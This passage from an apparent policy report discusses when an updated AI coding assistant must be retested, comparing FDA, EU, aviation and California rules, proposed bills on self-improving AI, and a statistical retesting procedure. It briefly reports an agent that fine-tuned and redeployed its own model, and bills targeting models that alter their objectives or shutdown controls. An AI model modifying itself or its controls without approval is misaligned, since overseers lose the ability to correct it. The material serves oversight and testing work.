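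A KL penalty is a reasonable addition. Unlike in the experiments above, the company could measure the divergence only on requests where the assistant's behavior should stay the same, leaving out the bug fixes it is trying to teach. This should reduce the penalty's interference with new skills, although Kaczér and colleagues didn't test that version. The penalty should always compare the assistant with the thoroughly tested package, because comparing it with last week's version would allow slow drift. An acceptance rule such as Two-Gate can then check each finished update, but it needs to measure harm as well as the share of bugs fixed.

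The company can leave out certified weight ranges, which don't yet work for a network this deep. It can also leave out voting among hundreds of copies, which would be too slow or expensive for an assistant that people use all day. It has little reason to limit the number of trained parameters for safety, though it may want a small adapter because it's cheaper to train and store.

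## Decide when an updated system must be tested again

The company has to test its coding assistant no matter how carefully it constrains it, but it can't spend weeks on expert testing after every update, so it needs a threshold for when to repeat the full tests. Regulators have faced a similar problem with medical devices, aircraft and AI models, and they have based their thresholds on quite different measures.

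Two examples show the differences. The small update is the 13-parameter one that raised a model's math score from 76% to 91%. In the large retraining, which is hypothetical, a company retrains the same model using 40% as much computation as the original training, perhaps to replace text it has no license for, and finds that the model's scores and output probabilities have barely changed.

### Medical devices

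The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats patients. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency called an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes with use through a defined learning process.

This distinction doesn't fit language models well. A model with frozen weights can give different answers to the same question because the software around it picks tokens at random, and saved notes can change its answers from one week to the next.

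The FDA now lets device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that manufacturers can then make those changes without a separate authorization for each one. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) suggests that such plans may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

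Suppose hospital software built on the model calculates drug doses, and the small update improves its arithmetic. If the plan covers this kind of retraining and the new version passes the plan's tests, the manufacturer can release it. Without a plan, the manufacturer has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or would greatly alter the intended use, regardless of how many weights changed. The small update probably could affect effectiveness, because it raises accuracy by 15 points. The manufacturer would have to test the software to find out whether the large retraining had changed anything relevant. If it hadn't, a written record of that would probably be enough.

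### Two European thresholds

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count. The small update might qualify because it would make the dose calculator's stated accuracy out of date, but a more accurate calculator could still comply. The large retraining probably wouldn't qualify if the tests correctly showed that nothing had changed.

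For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the European Commission uses the amount of computation instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties under the Commission's guidelines if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The firm says the Commission assumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

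We can estimate how far the small update falls below that line. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 7.6 billion weights and learned from about 18 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so

**original training ≈ 6 × 7.6 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 8.2 × 10²³ operations**

A third of that is 2.7 × 10²³ operations, which is the threshold. The small update made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem in each pass, for a total of 90,000 answers. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, and each token took two operations per weight to generate and six to train on, the update would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. It would have to be about 50,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The large retraining, at 40%, exceeds it.

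Whether retraining creates a new model also depends on who does it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), later training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines, and the computation threshold applies only to other companies. The large retraining would therefore give new duties to an outside company but leave the original developer with the same model.

The European Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as a balance between innovation and regulation, and says the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. The threshold is a defensible way to decide which companies must file documents, but it would be a very poor guide to which updates need testing, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code would almost certainly fall below it.

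### Aircraft and frontier models

European aviation guidance is much stricter about learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models whose weights stay fixed after approval. In an aircraft system, both updates would count as design changes because each would produce a model that differs from the approved one. The manufacturer would have to show whether the change affected safety. No update would be missed for being small, but the manufacturer would have to do this review even when behavior stayed the same, which would be hard with a new version every five hours.

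California's SB 53 leaves more of this decision to the developer. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 100 times as many as Qwen2.5-7B, so it wouldn't cover either update, though it could cover a similar change to a much larger model. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide which changes qualify.

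A developer could sensibly base that decision on measured abilities, or on something as crude as the version number. The law addresses catastrophic risk, such as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). A developer might therefore reasonably decide that better grade-school math doesn't matter, but the same kind of update could improve the system's hacking ability.

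| Rule | What it measures | Small update | Large retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Intended use, safety and effectiveness | Probably a new submission, unless a plan covers it | Probably only a record, once tests confirm no change |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance and intended purpose, for unplanned changes | Unclear | Probably not a substantial modification |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Share of the original training computation | Far below the threshold | Above it for an outside company; doesn't apply to the original developer |
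| European aviation guidance | Departure from the approved design | Design change | Design change |
| California's SB 53 (for a large enough model) | The developer's own published criteria | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |

None of these rules treats an update as minor because only the weights changed.

### Bills on self-improving AI

In 2026, US lawmakers proposed several bills on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Most of them focus on what a system can do, or on how much it does without people, rather than on whether it rewrites its own code. Restricting a system to weight updates would therefore not by itself be a way to comply with those bills.

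Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article in Reason. It would instead ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can automate such research, so the ban may cover systems in use today.

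Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that another of the traits is a system's capacity to modify its own functions. An update that engineers design and run doesn't seem to fit this description, whatever its size. But the agent in Irregular's experiments fine-tuned the model it was running on and put the new version into use. A system can therefore modify its own functions through weight updates alone. Because the trait is a capacity, a system could also have it without ever using it.

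Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to also include systems that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across many tasks. A model's legality could then depend on what abilities a small update might bring out, so a developer would need something like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss to test for them.

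Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit recursive self-improvement until the federal government has safeguards in place and an agency approves it. The prohibition would also cover models that independently alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. This description comes from Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, which relies on CNBC's account of a summary, so the final wording may differ. Shutdown controls are usually code, but a language model has no file that lists its core objectives. A model that chose its own training data and gradually came to value user approval over honest answers might well have changed its objectives through weight updates alone.

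California lawmakers proposed limits on self-improving AI on December 7. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement. Such a cap could slow large research programs, but it would hardly affect updates that need as little computing power as the 13-parameter one.

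The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The bill wouldn't ban anything, and the Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, the co-sponsor, says that developers' participation would stay voluntary.

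*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a House discussion draft from June, comes closest to reversing the weights-only assumption. It defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" behind a particular mathematical function. Read literally, this definition means that changing one weight produces a different model, while connecting the model to a live database doesn't.

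### A retesting procedure

A company can do better than these thresholds by measuring behavior directly. It should run a short automatic test after every update and repeat the full tests whenever the results cross a limit it set in advance.

The short test uses three fixed sets of inputs to compare the updated assistant with a saved reference, which should be the thoroughly tested package described earlier. The limits below are examples, and a company should set its own based on how much harm a failure could do.

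| Test set | Example for the coding assistant | Repeat the full tests if |
|---|---|---|
| Trained inputs | 500 new bug reports like those in the training data | The share fixed moves by more than 5 points in either direction |
| Unrelated inputs | 1,000 questions about medicine, money, law and other kinds of code | More than 60 answers differ in substance from the reference's |
| High-stakes inputs | 3,000 tasks that give it a chance to delete files, reveal a password or weaken a permission check | It does so even once without permission |

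An improvement should trigger the full tests, just as a decline should. A sudden gain may mean that the update has brought out an ability nobody had measured, and that ability could also make the assistant better at something dangerous.

The company sets the limit of 60 answers by comparing two runs of the reference. Because the software picks tokens at random, the two runs will disagree on some questions. Suppose they disagree on 40 out of 1,000. That count typically varies by √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6, so more than 60 disagreements would be very unlikely if the update had changed nothing. Without this comparison, the company might mistake randomness for a change in behavior, or set the limit too high to detect a real one.

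The small update would trigger the full tests because it raised the score on the trained inputs by 15 points. The large retraining would stay within all three limits, but a model can learn a lot from trillions of tokens without showing it in ordinary answers. A large amount of new training data is therefore a good reason to look for hidden abilities, even though computation is a poor measure of how much behavior has changed.

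To do that, the company can fine-tune copies of the reference and the new version on the same few demonstrations, then compare them. Suppose both score zero on a set of break-in exercises before fine-tuning. After ten demonstrations, the reference solves 5% of similar exercises and the new version solves 40%. The update has made that ability much easier to bring out, and a later round of routine training might bring it out by accident. This test takes more work than the others, so the company could save it for updates with a lot of new data, updates that trigger the full tests, and any version whose weights customers can fine-tune.

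With each test result, the company should record exactly what it tested: the weights, system prompt, saved notes, tools and permissions, scaffold code, and settings for picking tokens. A new prompt or tool should go through the same short test as new weights, since three lines of instructions apparently caused most of Grok's trouble in July 2025. Saved notes are harder to handle because they may change every hour. The company can run the tests with several real collections of notes and repeat them on a schedule, even when nobody has knowingly changed anything.

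### How many trials are enough

Suppose the updated assistant gets 300 chances to delete a file without asking and never does so. By the 3/n rule used earlier for misaligned answers, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the assistant faces 2,000 such decisions a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 unapproved deletions a day. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials, which is why the high-stakes set above has that many. Ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. These figures assume that the trials are varied and resemble real use, because 300 runs of one task reveal little about other tasks.

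Detecting an increase takes more trials than checking for zero failures. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the company needs about 2,300 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

Repeated attempts weaken the test further. A version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the company tests 20 slightly different versions and each still fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. After a failure, the company should find the cause before it tries again, and test the repaired version on new tasks that weren't used in the repair.
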